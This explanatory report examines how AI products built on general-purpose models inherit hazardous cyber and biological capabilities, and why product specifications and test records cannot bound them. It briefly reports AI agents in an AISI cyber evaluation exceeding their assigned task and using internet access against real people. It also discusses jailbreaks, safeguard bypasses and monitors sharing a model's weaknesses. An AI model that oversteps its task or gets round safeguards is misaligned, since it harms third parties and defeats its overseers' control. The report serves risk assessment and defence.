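# Hazardous Capabilities That AI Products Inherit from Their Underlying Models

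## What does it mean for a product to inherit a hazardous capability?

An inherited hazard, or pass-through hazard, is a dangerous capability that an AI product has only because its underlying model has it. A furniture shop's customer service chatbot, for example, needs information about sofas, delivery dates and refunds. If the shop built it on a large model that can also give real help with pathogens or with breaking into computer networks, the chatbot inherits those abilities, even though its job doesn't require them. The shop did not ask for them and very likely never tested for them.

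Older AI systems rarely raised this problem. Developers used to design each system for a single objective, such as playing a game or forecasting the weather, but the field then moved to generalist models that serve as the basis for many applications (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). Under a definition that the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) borrows, these *general-purpose models* can handle many different tasks, including some that their makers never deliberately trained them to do.

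A model's abilities come from training. In the long first stage, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers expose a model to billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. These strengths, called the model's *weights*, contain whatever the model has learned. Developers don't add abilities one at a time, and the abilities they want often depend on the same underlying skills as the ones they don't. For example, the report notes that systems that write working code also help create malware.

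### How a shop builds on someone else's model

Developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars by the start of 2026, so few organisations do it and most others build on their work. The *provider* is the organisation that trains a general-purpose model and releases it or serves it to others. The *product maker* builds an application on a model it did not train, and the *wrapper* is everything it puts around the unchanged model. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other parts.

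Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for people building products with its Claude models, shows how to build a support agent for an imaginary car insurer. The furniture shop could follow it almost line by line.

The shop starts by writing instructions in ordinary English. They give the assistant a name and a role, list the subjects it may discuss, show a few example conversations and end with prohibitions, such as making no promises on the company's behalf. Next, the shop adds documents containing its opening hours, product descriptions and returns policy. If there are too many to include every time, it adds *retrieval*, software that searches its files for passages relevant to the customer's question and gives the model only those. Then it connects tools. The insurer's assistant has a tool that takes details of the car and the driver's age and returns a monthly premium. The shop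 would want one that looks up orders. The model produces a request to use the tool, the shop's own code runs it, and the result goes back to the model as more text. Many products also have *filters*, which scan questions or answers and block harmful content.

When a customer types a question, the application sends it to the model along with the instructions, the conversation so far and the descriptions of the tools. This doesn't change the model's weights. In Anthropic's example code, most of the instructions are sent as the opening message of the conversation, where a customer's message would otherwise go. The shop has narrowed what it asks the model to do, but it uses the same model as every other customer of the provider.

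Providers try to make models give some instructions more weight than others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a ranking of instructions from OpenAI, developers (the product makers) and users, in which the higher authority prevails in a conflict. No one can override a small set of safety rules at the top. This ranking gives the shop's instructions some weight against a customer's. But OpenAI describes it as something it instructs the model to follow, so it protects the product only to the extent that the model obeys it.

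*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with the teams behind 20 deployed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with the help of tools. Fourteen teams used an off-the-shelf model without changing its weights, and 17 used closed models, whose weights the provider does not release. The researchers found their first interviewees through their own professional networks and finished in November 2025, so the exact shares are uncertain, but unchanged models were clearly the norm. Some product makers *fine-tune* the model, training it a little more on their own examples. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) argues that this does not produce a narrow system, because fine-tuning modifies a model that already works, and the result still draws on the broad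 internal representation the model had before.

### Why a coding assistant is a different case

Suppose a software company builds a second product on the same model, an assistant that finds mistakes in a customer's program and writes corrections. It is built in much the same way, with different instructions and more powerful tools, but its hazards are different.

For the shop's assistant, requests for malicious code and questions about pathogens are both *out-of-domain*, meaning outside the subject the product is meant to handle. A *scope restriction* (any measure to keep the product to its own subject) would exclude both if it held, and the shop would lose nothing. Pathogen questions are out-of-domain for the coding assistant too, but the hazard of malicious code is *in-domain*. A program's owner wants the assistant to find security flaws, and so does an attacker, and the two may type nearly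 the same request. No rule about subject matter can separate the good use from the bad one.

The same model can therefore bring the same capability into two products and leave their makers with quite different problems.

### Checking a product and searching a model

Engineers normally keep a component's behaviour within limits by writing down what it should do and then checking that it does. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) defines a *specification* as a description of a system's expected behaviour, inputs and outputs, and *verification* as establishing that the system meets it. The paper divides a specification into a statement of what the task should accomplish and a way of checking the result. For example, "Solve x³ − x = 0" states the task completely, and anyone can check a proposed answer by substituting it into the equation.

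An *application specification* likewise states what a whole product is meant to do, for whom and under what conditions. Much of it is testable, though it will never be as precise as an equation. Anthropic suggests that the insurer aim for 95% of responses on topic, correct handover to a human in 95% of cases, and complete accuracy in quotes. A support team can measure these rates in a sample of conversations. When a product fails at its intended task, its maker can also use the specification to identify what to repair. For example, a car dealer's chatbot once agreed to sell a recent Chevrolet for one dollar. As a remedy, Stoica and colleagues propose writing down the rules for a valid offer, such as a minimum price, and monitoring offers against them.

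Models are harder to test. Wang and colleagues explain why by comparing language models with task-specific AI, such as a system that predicts whether a borrower will repay. Its developers train it on some past loans, then test it by comparing its predictions for other past loans with what those borrowers did. The target is clear, the range of inputs is limited, and another team with the same data can repeat the test. A language model learns, roughly, by filling in missing words, which gives evaluators no such target. They instead measure general abilities like reasoning, using sets of questions that often look little like the work people later give the model.

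No complete list of a model's functions exists, so testers search for dangerous abilities by thinking of something harmful the model might be able to do, trying to get it to do that, and moving on to the next idea. A success is informative, but a failure may mean either that the ability is absent or that they asked in the wrong way. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described assessment as mainly trying the model on various inputs, and warned that such tests often miss hazards and give no quantitative guarantee of safety. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, still finds an "evaluation gap" between pre-release test results and real-world usefulness or risk.

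### The hope that the product restores what the model lost

Unlike the general-purpose model beneath it, a product has a stated purpose, so there is some hope of verifying it in the ordinary way. Benthall and Clark (2025) argue in *Validity Is What You Need* that the testing that matters has to happen at the application, because a provider can give only general assurances while the people who depend on an application have specific needs. (Both work at Monitaur, an AI governance vendor, and so have a commercial interest in this conclusion.) They add that once a company has defined its goals well enough to test them, it can often replace the large model with something smaller and simpler. Doing so should also remove the large model's hazards, but this doesn't help a company that keeps the large model.

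Wang and colleagues reach a related position from a legal perspective. They want regulators to focus on uses and consequences, because the same model can write children's stories and draft legal documents, and the risks of those two uses have little in common. They think rules for models in general end up broad and shallow.

This seems right for most of what can go wrong with a shop's assistant. Whether a wrong answer about refunds matters depends on the shop, its customers and local law, and the provider knows none of these. It works less well for harms unrelated to the assistant's purpose. Established guidance asks organisations to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that most do not list misuse scenarios systematically. They also find no standard way for the makers of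 such products to list what they depend on, or to settle how responsibility is divided where one company's work meets another's. A furniture shop that made a conscientious list of misuses would include fraudulent refunds and abusive language, but probably not help with nerve agents.

Even Wang and colleagues would allow rules tied to the technology itself where regulating its uses is impractical, where the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and where the benefits outweigh the harms. Help with biological weapons looks like a good candidate for such rules.

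### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) name the two approaches in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. *Downstream* safety is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product in its context of use. In their example, a humanoid robot in a care home may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. *Upstream* safety concerns the general-purpose model before anyone has decided what it will be used for. Providers test whether the model could help someone develop a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, and add safeguards based on the results.

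The three authors come from the downstream tradition and hold that people can assess benefit or risk only in the context of an application. They observe that in some tests, *jailbreaks* (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent) succeed tens of percent of the time. Safety engineers may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million operations. The authors still decline to call the jailbreak rates unacceptable, because that depends on where the model is used.

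This principle holds less well for inherited hazards. If someone gets usable help with a weapon from the shop's assistant, the shop's context does very little to limit the damage. The victims may have no connection to the shop, and the answer is as dangerous as it would have been from any other product. Context still affects how easily the person gets the answer, through the tools and filters the shop has chosen, but the shop can no longer use it to judge how bad the outcome could be.

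Safety engineers speak of a "particular risk" when one part can fail with consequences far beyond its own function, as when an aircraft engine bursts and cuts fuel and hydraulic lines. McDermid and colleagues suggest that the dangerous capabilities providers test for are best thought of in this way. They propose using what providers learn about a model in the safety analysis of each product.

### Three claims to test

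The worry about inherited hazards consists of three claims. The first is that the product still has the capability, and the second is that someone can reach it. The second depends on the first, but the first can be true of a product even when the other two are false.

A hazardous capability of the underlying model persists in a product built on it. A wrapper does not change the model's weights, so it can at most *suppress* the capability, which then remains in the model but normally does not show. *Removal* would mean that the capability is no longer there to draw out. Siddiqui and colleagues insist on this distinction and classify measures around the model as conditional by design. A product does not inherit the capability if its maker picks a model without it or if the provider has truly removed it. Inheritance also matters little if the model gives no *uplift*, which is how much more a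 person can achieve with the model than with the other tools and information available.

For a product to inherit a hazardous capability, users must also be able to reach it. A capability can persist in the underlying model without being reachable. If a shop lets its model do nothing except choose which of twelve prepared replies to display, customers will only ever see those replies, however capable the model is. Most assistants answer in free text, and researchers have to test how far a determined person can get with them.

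A product's specification does not limit the hazardous capability it inherits. The claim is that even if the shop's assistant passes every test its maker wrote, on refunds, tone and staying on topic, those results set no limit on the dangerous help a person could get from it. This could be true even of a product that nobody has managed to break, because nothing in the specification would give its maker grounds to expect that record to continue. The claim would not hold for the shop whose assistant has only twelve replies, because a tester can read them all in a minute.

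## What biological and cyber capabilities do current models bring into products?

The evidence about current models' dangerous abilities is best for cyberattacks, because evaluators can build a computer network, direct a model to attack it and see how far it gets. The evidence in biology is less direct, because evaluators can't let a model make a pathogen.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model for cyber work, and limited access to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. The companies used the model to secure their own software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the programme as a way to reduce the risks of broad access. A furniture shop could not build its assistant on Mythos Preview, so the assistant could not inherit the model's capabilities.

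The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview in two ways. In *capture-the-flag* challenges, a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve something hidden there. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. Each challenge tests an isolated skill, but a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model must take over from start to finish. The first, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

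These ranges were easier than many real networks because the model started with network access, faced no active defenders, and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Despite the restriction, this level of ability soon reached products. In later tests by AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 was already available in ChatGPT and to product makers.

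### Finding flaws and exploiting them

To break into software, an attacker has to find a flaw and then develop an *exploit*, a way of using the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both. In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found good support for a leap in only one of them.

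Epoch AI combined about fifteen *benchmarks* (standard sets of test tasks), most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The gap between the two models appeared on newer, harder benchmarks. Some people had reasonably thought the models equal because they looked at an earlier version of Mythos Preview or at benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

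Epoch AI found no comparable benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at how many flaws organisations had recorded. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools.

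The Decoder reports some contrary evidence from the security firm XBOW, which found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6. XBOW called the model's precision unprecedented for the amount of text processed, which a bigger budget wouldn't explain. This is one firm's test, and Epoch AI's more cautious conclusion still seems right: the model was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite researcher, but its predecessors were already good at it. Its clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

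For the coding assistant in the previous section, much of the in-domain hazard therefore existed before April 2026, because models that anyone could build on were already good at finding flaws.

### Models that product makers can use

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. It was also the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI, a model meets this threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human intervention. A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds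 the condition that the model has "the right tools and access".

Expert-led tests supported the rating. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the outside evaluator Irregular, says that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. That suggests a limit, but it doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's rating, because "hardened" can cover many levels of defence.

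AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no weak path planted for the model to find, and its security controls were stronger. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run. The table gives AISI's results on all three ranges. The run counts for Zero Energy come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

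| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version tested | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
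| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model use, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such progress changes the risk for every organisation.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. So Zero Energy resolves only part of the doubt AISI expressed in April. It shows that the models can get into a network with much better security, but not how they would do against people who notice the intrusion and respond.

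Product makers can get some of this ability without buying from a leading provider, by using open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. AISI cautions that these results don't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

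AISI also estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert needs. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. If a shop moves its assistant to a newer model each year, the assistant's underlying cyber abilities may grow this quickly even though its specification stays the same.

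### Biology

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, one level below "Critical", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The most detailed outside evidence on Astra is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, an independent evaluator specialising in biological risks, received access to Astra about three weeks before its public release.

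On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions, the model scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. It scored about the same on a revised version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. Both scores were about three percentage points above GPT-6 Astra's, but the new model did worse than its predecessor on two other biology tests. SecureBio therefore describes the results as continued strength without a distinct jump.

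It also tested whether the model could complete longer projects. In one test, an agent had to reproduce a published biological AI tool from the papers about it. A version without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, in some cases beating the published baseline. This is computer work, which current models are already good at.

SecureBio's tests measure what the model can do, but not how much better a person would do with its help. Even a score of 61% on a virology test, nearly three times what experts achieve, doesn't measure that uplift. To measure it, researchers would have to give the same task to two similar groups, one with the model and one with only the internet and other ordinary tools, and compare their results. If the study found no difference, that would suggest that the model's knowledge wasn't what the participants lacked.

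### Why scores and uplift can diverge

In laboratory work, experiments fail, images are ambiguous and observations conflict. Benchmarks built around charts and images chosen for scientific papers may miss this, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, so OpenAI created a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. A model that interprets such data well could help a beginner more than one that only knows the textbook, but the beginner would still have to do the physical work.

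Other tests for the GPT-6.2 models are designed to be closer to real research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics had not yet made public, so it can't recall the answers. Another measures how much of a laboratory workflow the model can complete alone, using harmless organisms and a simulated laboratory. Both are more realistic than an exam, but neither tests a person using the model in a real laboratory.

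Uplift also depends on what people can already do without the model. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that revealed the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have helped an attacker a great deal, but the same answer today gives an attacker nothing because every scanner detects the flaw. A dangerous capability can therefore matter less as other tools catch up, though this does little to reduce the overall danger if those tools are equally dangerous.

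Errors also reduce uplift. A beginner gains little from a model if only some of its answers work and only an expert can tell which. Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms may therefore matter more to an inexperienced attacker than its ability to find additional flaws. In May 2026, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* suggested that the next phase of cybersecurity might depend on how well people direct such models and check their work. The Zero Energy runs, which had no human help, have since weakened this point for attacks on undefended networks, though checking flaws in real software may still require people.

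Scores can also understate what a model can do. AISI limited how much text Mythos Preview could process on each attempt at a cyber range, and its performance was still improving when it reached the limit. A determined attacker could let it process more. Scores also hide real differences between models when several get nearly everything right, as on the benchmarks that Epoch AI found close to their maximum.

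### Testing before and after safeguards

Evaluators can test a model with or without its safeguards, and the results mean different things. Suppose someone asks the furniture shop's assistant for help with a pathogen. A test with full safeguards shows what an ordinary customer would get, most likely a refusal. A test without them shows how much help the model could give if the safeguards failed.

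SecureBio's assessment shows why testing a finished service can't replace testing the model without its external safeguards. It tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that had the same underlying model but different protections. In one early version, OpenAI had switched off the separate classifiers that block dangerous biological requests, leaving only the model's own training to refuse them. This version refused only 2.1% of requests on a high-risk benchmark, whereas earlier models tested in the same way had refused all of them. With full safeguards on, every version refused every request, so a test of the finished service alone would not have revealed that one layer of protection was almost missing. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

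*Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should publish test results for their models both with and without safeguards, and illustrates this with four models that were current in early 2025. The researchers lacked access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70% to 75% of the knowledge questions right, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it got only 45% of the knowledge questions right.

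o1 depended much more on its safeguards than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, because it had more hazardous knowledge to expose if they failed. Measuring only refusals would have made the two models look equally safe, while o1 would have looked as dangerous as GPT-4o if only knowledge had been measured. The demonstration was small and used arbitrary risk thresholds, and the models are now old, but the same reasoning applies to newer ones.

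When *Mind the Mitigation Gap* appeared, few companies published test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did for o1. Anthropic reported results from versions of its models that rarely refused, Google reported only results with safeguards on, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation at all for its R1 model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts for capabilities and safeguards, but readers still need to check what each test covered. For example, the jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cover the model without the public service's additional safeguards, so they measure one layer of protection.

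A product maker has a practical reason to want both results. If two models refuse dangerous requests equally often, the furniture shop would do better to choose the one with less dangerous knowledge, as long as it can answer questions about sofas. Publishing exact capability scores, however, could help attackers choose a model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* offers a weaker minimum, under which companies disclose only whether a model exceeds a preset capability threshold. That seems reasonable for the most sensitive tests, though it gives a product maker less information.

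Tests of models with safeguards on also need to include serious attempts to bypass those safeguards. The Decoder reports that AISI researchers found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious cyber requests after six hours of work, and could not verify whether OpenAI's later fixes worked.

Testing dangerous capabilities carries its own risks. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their assigned task and used their internet access to act against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring AISI introduced before resuming most of its work.

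### From models to products

The strongest evidence is for current models' ability to find and exploit flaws and take over realistic test networks without help. There is also good evidence that they can answer specialised virology questions better than most experts. This evidence does not directly show that they would defeat an actively defended network, or that a beginner with a model could make a biological weapon. The claim about defended networks requires less extrapolation, because the Zero Energy test network already resembles a real one in many ways.

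Nearly all of this evidence concerns models. Where SecureBio and AISI tested safeguards, those safeguards were the provider's own, and none of these evaluations tried to get dangerous help from a finished product such as a shop's assistant. The results apply to some products more than others. AISI directed its models to attack and gave them network access, which a shop has no reason to do. An assistant that can only look up orders can't carry out a 15-hour attack, although it might still advise someone who can. A coding assistant that runs programs is much closer to AISI's setup.

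In biology, the shop's assistant may be used in a way that resembles the test more closely than one would expect. SecureBio's knowledge tests consist of questions and answers, and the shop built its assistant to answer questions. If a user got past the assistant's instructions and the provider's safeguards, the assistant would need no special tools to pass on the model's biological knowledge.

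## Why can an application's specification not bound these hazards?

A specification does bound some things. If the furniture shop checks enough conversations, it can learn how often its assistant gets a delivery date wrong, and it can fix whatever causes the errors. The argument that this doesn't work for inherited hazards has four steps:

1. A specification covers what a product should do with the inputs its maker intends. Safety from misuse is a claim about every possible input, including inputs that someone has chosen in order to cause harm.
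2. Passing a test limits the failure rate only for inputs of the kind tested.
3. Some harmful requests fall inside the specification, so keeping a product to its subject doesn't exclude them.
4. Many products share one model, so one weakness in the model can make all of them fail.

### Intended inputs and all inputs

Most lines in the shop's specification describe how to respond to an expected input. For example, when a customer asks about a refund, the answer should follow the returns policy. The specification requires a correct output for every input in *I*, the set of inputs the shop intends to handle. Safety from misuse requires that no input in *A*, the set of everything a user can type, produces an output in *H*, the set of dangerous outputs.

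Meeting the first requirement doesn't guarantee meeting the other, because *A* contains far more than *I*. For example, an assistant could answer every refund question perfectly and also answer every question about pathogens.

*A* is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible twenty-word messages, though nearly all of them are gibberish. Size alone doesn't rule out a guarantee. A chip that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, too many to test, but engineers can show that it multiplies correctly by reasoning from the circuit's design, because the same few rules apply to every input. Nobody can yet reason this way from a large model's weights to a list of things it will never write, so testers have to rely on samples.

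### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the shop collects 3,000 requests for dangerous help, and its assistant refuses every one. The true failure rate could still be above zero. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant gives dangerous help in response to a random request of this kind. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

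(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last line holds because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 3,000 tests it gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000. If products built on the model receive a million similar requests a day, that rate would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests without a dangerous answer are too few to establish that.

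The calculation also depends on two assumptions that a product maker can easily break. One is that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 requests are rewordings of 30 questions, and the assistant treats all rewordings of a question alike, the shop has effectively run only 30 tests, and the bound is about 1 in 10.

The other assumption is that the tests resemble the requests the shop is worried about. Suppose the shop instead checks 3,000 ordinary customer conversations and finds no dangerous answers. It can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations contain one. But if only 1 customer in 100,000 asks for dangerous help, there is a 97% chance that the sample includes no such requests. The 1-in-1,000 bound would be correct even if the assistant answered all of these requests in full.

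Someone looking for a failure doesn't send a random sample of requests either. If 1 in 1,000 requests produces a failure, a person who sends about 700 independent requests has an even chance of at least one failure, and 3,000 requests raise the chance to 95%. A person who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts than these figures suggest, because they assume blind repetition. AISI's researchers found a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours.

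*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from a small test. A model's answer to the same request can vary, so a request that it refuses once may succeed later. The researchers therefore estimate each request's *elicitation probability*, the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A request with a probability of 1 in 200 will usually pass a single test, and an ordinary pass-or-fail record would then hide the risk.

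The highest elicitation probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of requests grows, so the researchers can measure the worst cases among a few hundred requests and extrapolate to a much larger number. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Their forecasts of the single worst request were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

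This improves on counting failures, and a provider could use it to estimate what a large volume of unskilled attempts would produce. But it assumes that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues generated their requests automatically and studied attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers. Neither their method nor the rule of three gives an upper limit on what someone could do with a new kind of attack.

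### Harmful requests inside the specification

The coding assistant's specification requires the hazardous ability. Suppose its maker sets a target of finding 90% of the flaws in a set of test programs. A model that does better on this target is more useful both to the owners of those programs and to anyone who wants to attack them, so even fully meeting the specification does not reduce the hazard.

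Because an owner and an attacker may make the same request, the maker needs information from outside the conversation, such as proof that the user owns the program. The maker can add this requirement to the specification, which covers who the product is for as well as what it does. Engineers know how to test an identity check, so this would help with private code. It would help much less with open-source software, because anyone may copy it and has a legitimate reason to inspect it.

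Staying on topic and avoiding harm are therefore separate properties. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, describes an assistant in a clinical research platform that should answer only questions about the platform's configuration and documentation. Recommending a treatment would be out of scope, even if the recommendation were medically correct. Most shop assistants would also go out of scope by writing a poem about a sofa, though the poem would harm nobody. A working exploit may be within the coding assistant's scope and still do a great deal of harm.

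A maker that measures only how well its product stays on topic will miss the second kind of case. Zhou makes adversarial misuse a separate category of testing because crafted inputs can make an unlikely failure probable, and normal functional tests may not reveal this.

### One model under many products

Safety engineers distinguish two kinds of failure that affect several systems together, though one event can be both. McDermid and colleagues explain that in a *common mode failure*, systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. In a *common cause failure*, one underlying problem, such as a flood or a loss of cooling, brings down several systems at nearly the same time.

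These failures undermine the usual reason for having a backup. Suppose each of two safeguards misses 1 dangerous request in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss the same request only once in a million requests, but if whatever defeats one also defeats the other, the combined rate is still 1 in 1,000. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for road vehicles, has a full clause on analysing such dependent failures (ISO, 2018).

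Suppose a furniture shop uses the same model to answer customers and to check the answers for dangerous content. The shop can't simply multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both steps will fail together, because the failures may not be independent. McDermid and colleagues warn that when developers adapt one general-purpose model to provide risk controls, the model's limitations could affect both the control and the thing it controls. They add that even two different models may have similar limitations if their makers trained them on the same data.

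A jailbreak that exploits a weakness in a model may work in a shop's assistant, a bank's assistant and a homework helper built on it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* tells providers to check whether correlated failures across high-stakes uses could have severe or catastrophic effects.

Wrappers differ, so a jailbreak that works on one product may not work on another. This gives limited protection, because an attacker can choose among the products. If 99 products built on a model block a request and one answers it, the attacker can use that one. Each maker's specification covers only its own product, so a shop with an excellent assistant can do nothing about another maker's carelessness.

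Products that share a model also share its updates. Zhou points out that when a provider releases a new version, a product's behaviour can change without any visible change in the product's code. The shop's 3,000 clean tests would then be evidence about the old model. The same update could leave hundreds of other makers with out-of-date evidence on the same day.

### How functional safety finds hazards

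Engineers were building products around dangerous components long before chatbots existed. *Functional safety* is the part of their work that deals with harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and its general standard is IEC 61508. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* describes how analysts identify hazards, estimate the worst harm each could cause and how likely it is, and compare the result with an acceptable level of risk. If the risk is too high, they redesign the system or add functions that reduce it.

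ISO 26262 adapts this standard to road vehicles. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) has engineers begin with an *item definition*, a description of the system under analysis. They then carry out a hazard analysis to find *hazardous events*, which are combinations of a hazard, a way of operating the vehicle and a situation. *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture* (2021) gives the example of brakes failing in eco-driving mode on a highway. The engineers consider how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the people involved could control the event. They use these assessments to derive safety goals and more detailed requirements.

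The method works well when a hazard is a deviation from the system's function. One technique, the *hazard and operability study*, prompts analysts with words such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than". For the shop's refund function, analysts would see from these prompts that the assistant might withhold a refund that is due, grant one that isn't, refund too much or pay the wrong customer. Analysts using this technique might well have foreseen the car dealer's one-dollar Chevrolet offer.

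It is much less likely to lead the shop to pathogens. "Other than" could in principle cover anything else the assistant might produce, but analysts usually fill in such prompts from what they know about how the components can fail. To put virology on the list, someone at the shop would have to know that the model can help with virology, which they would learn from testing the model rather than from thinking about refunds.

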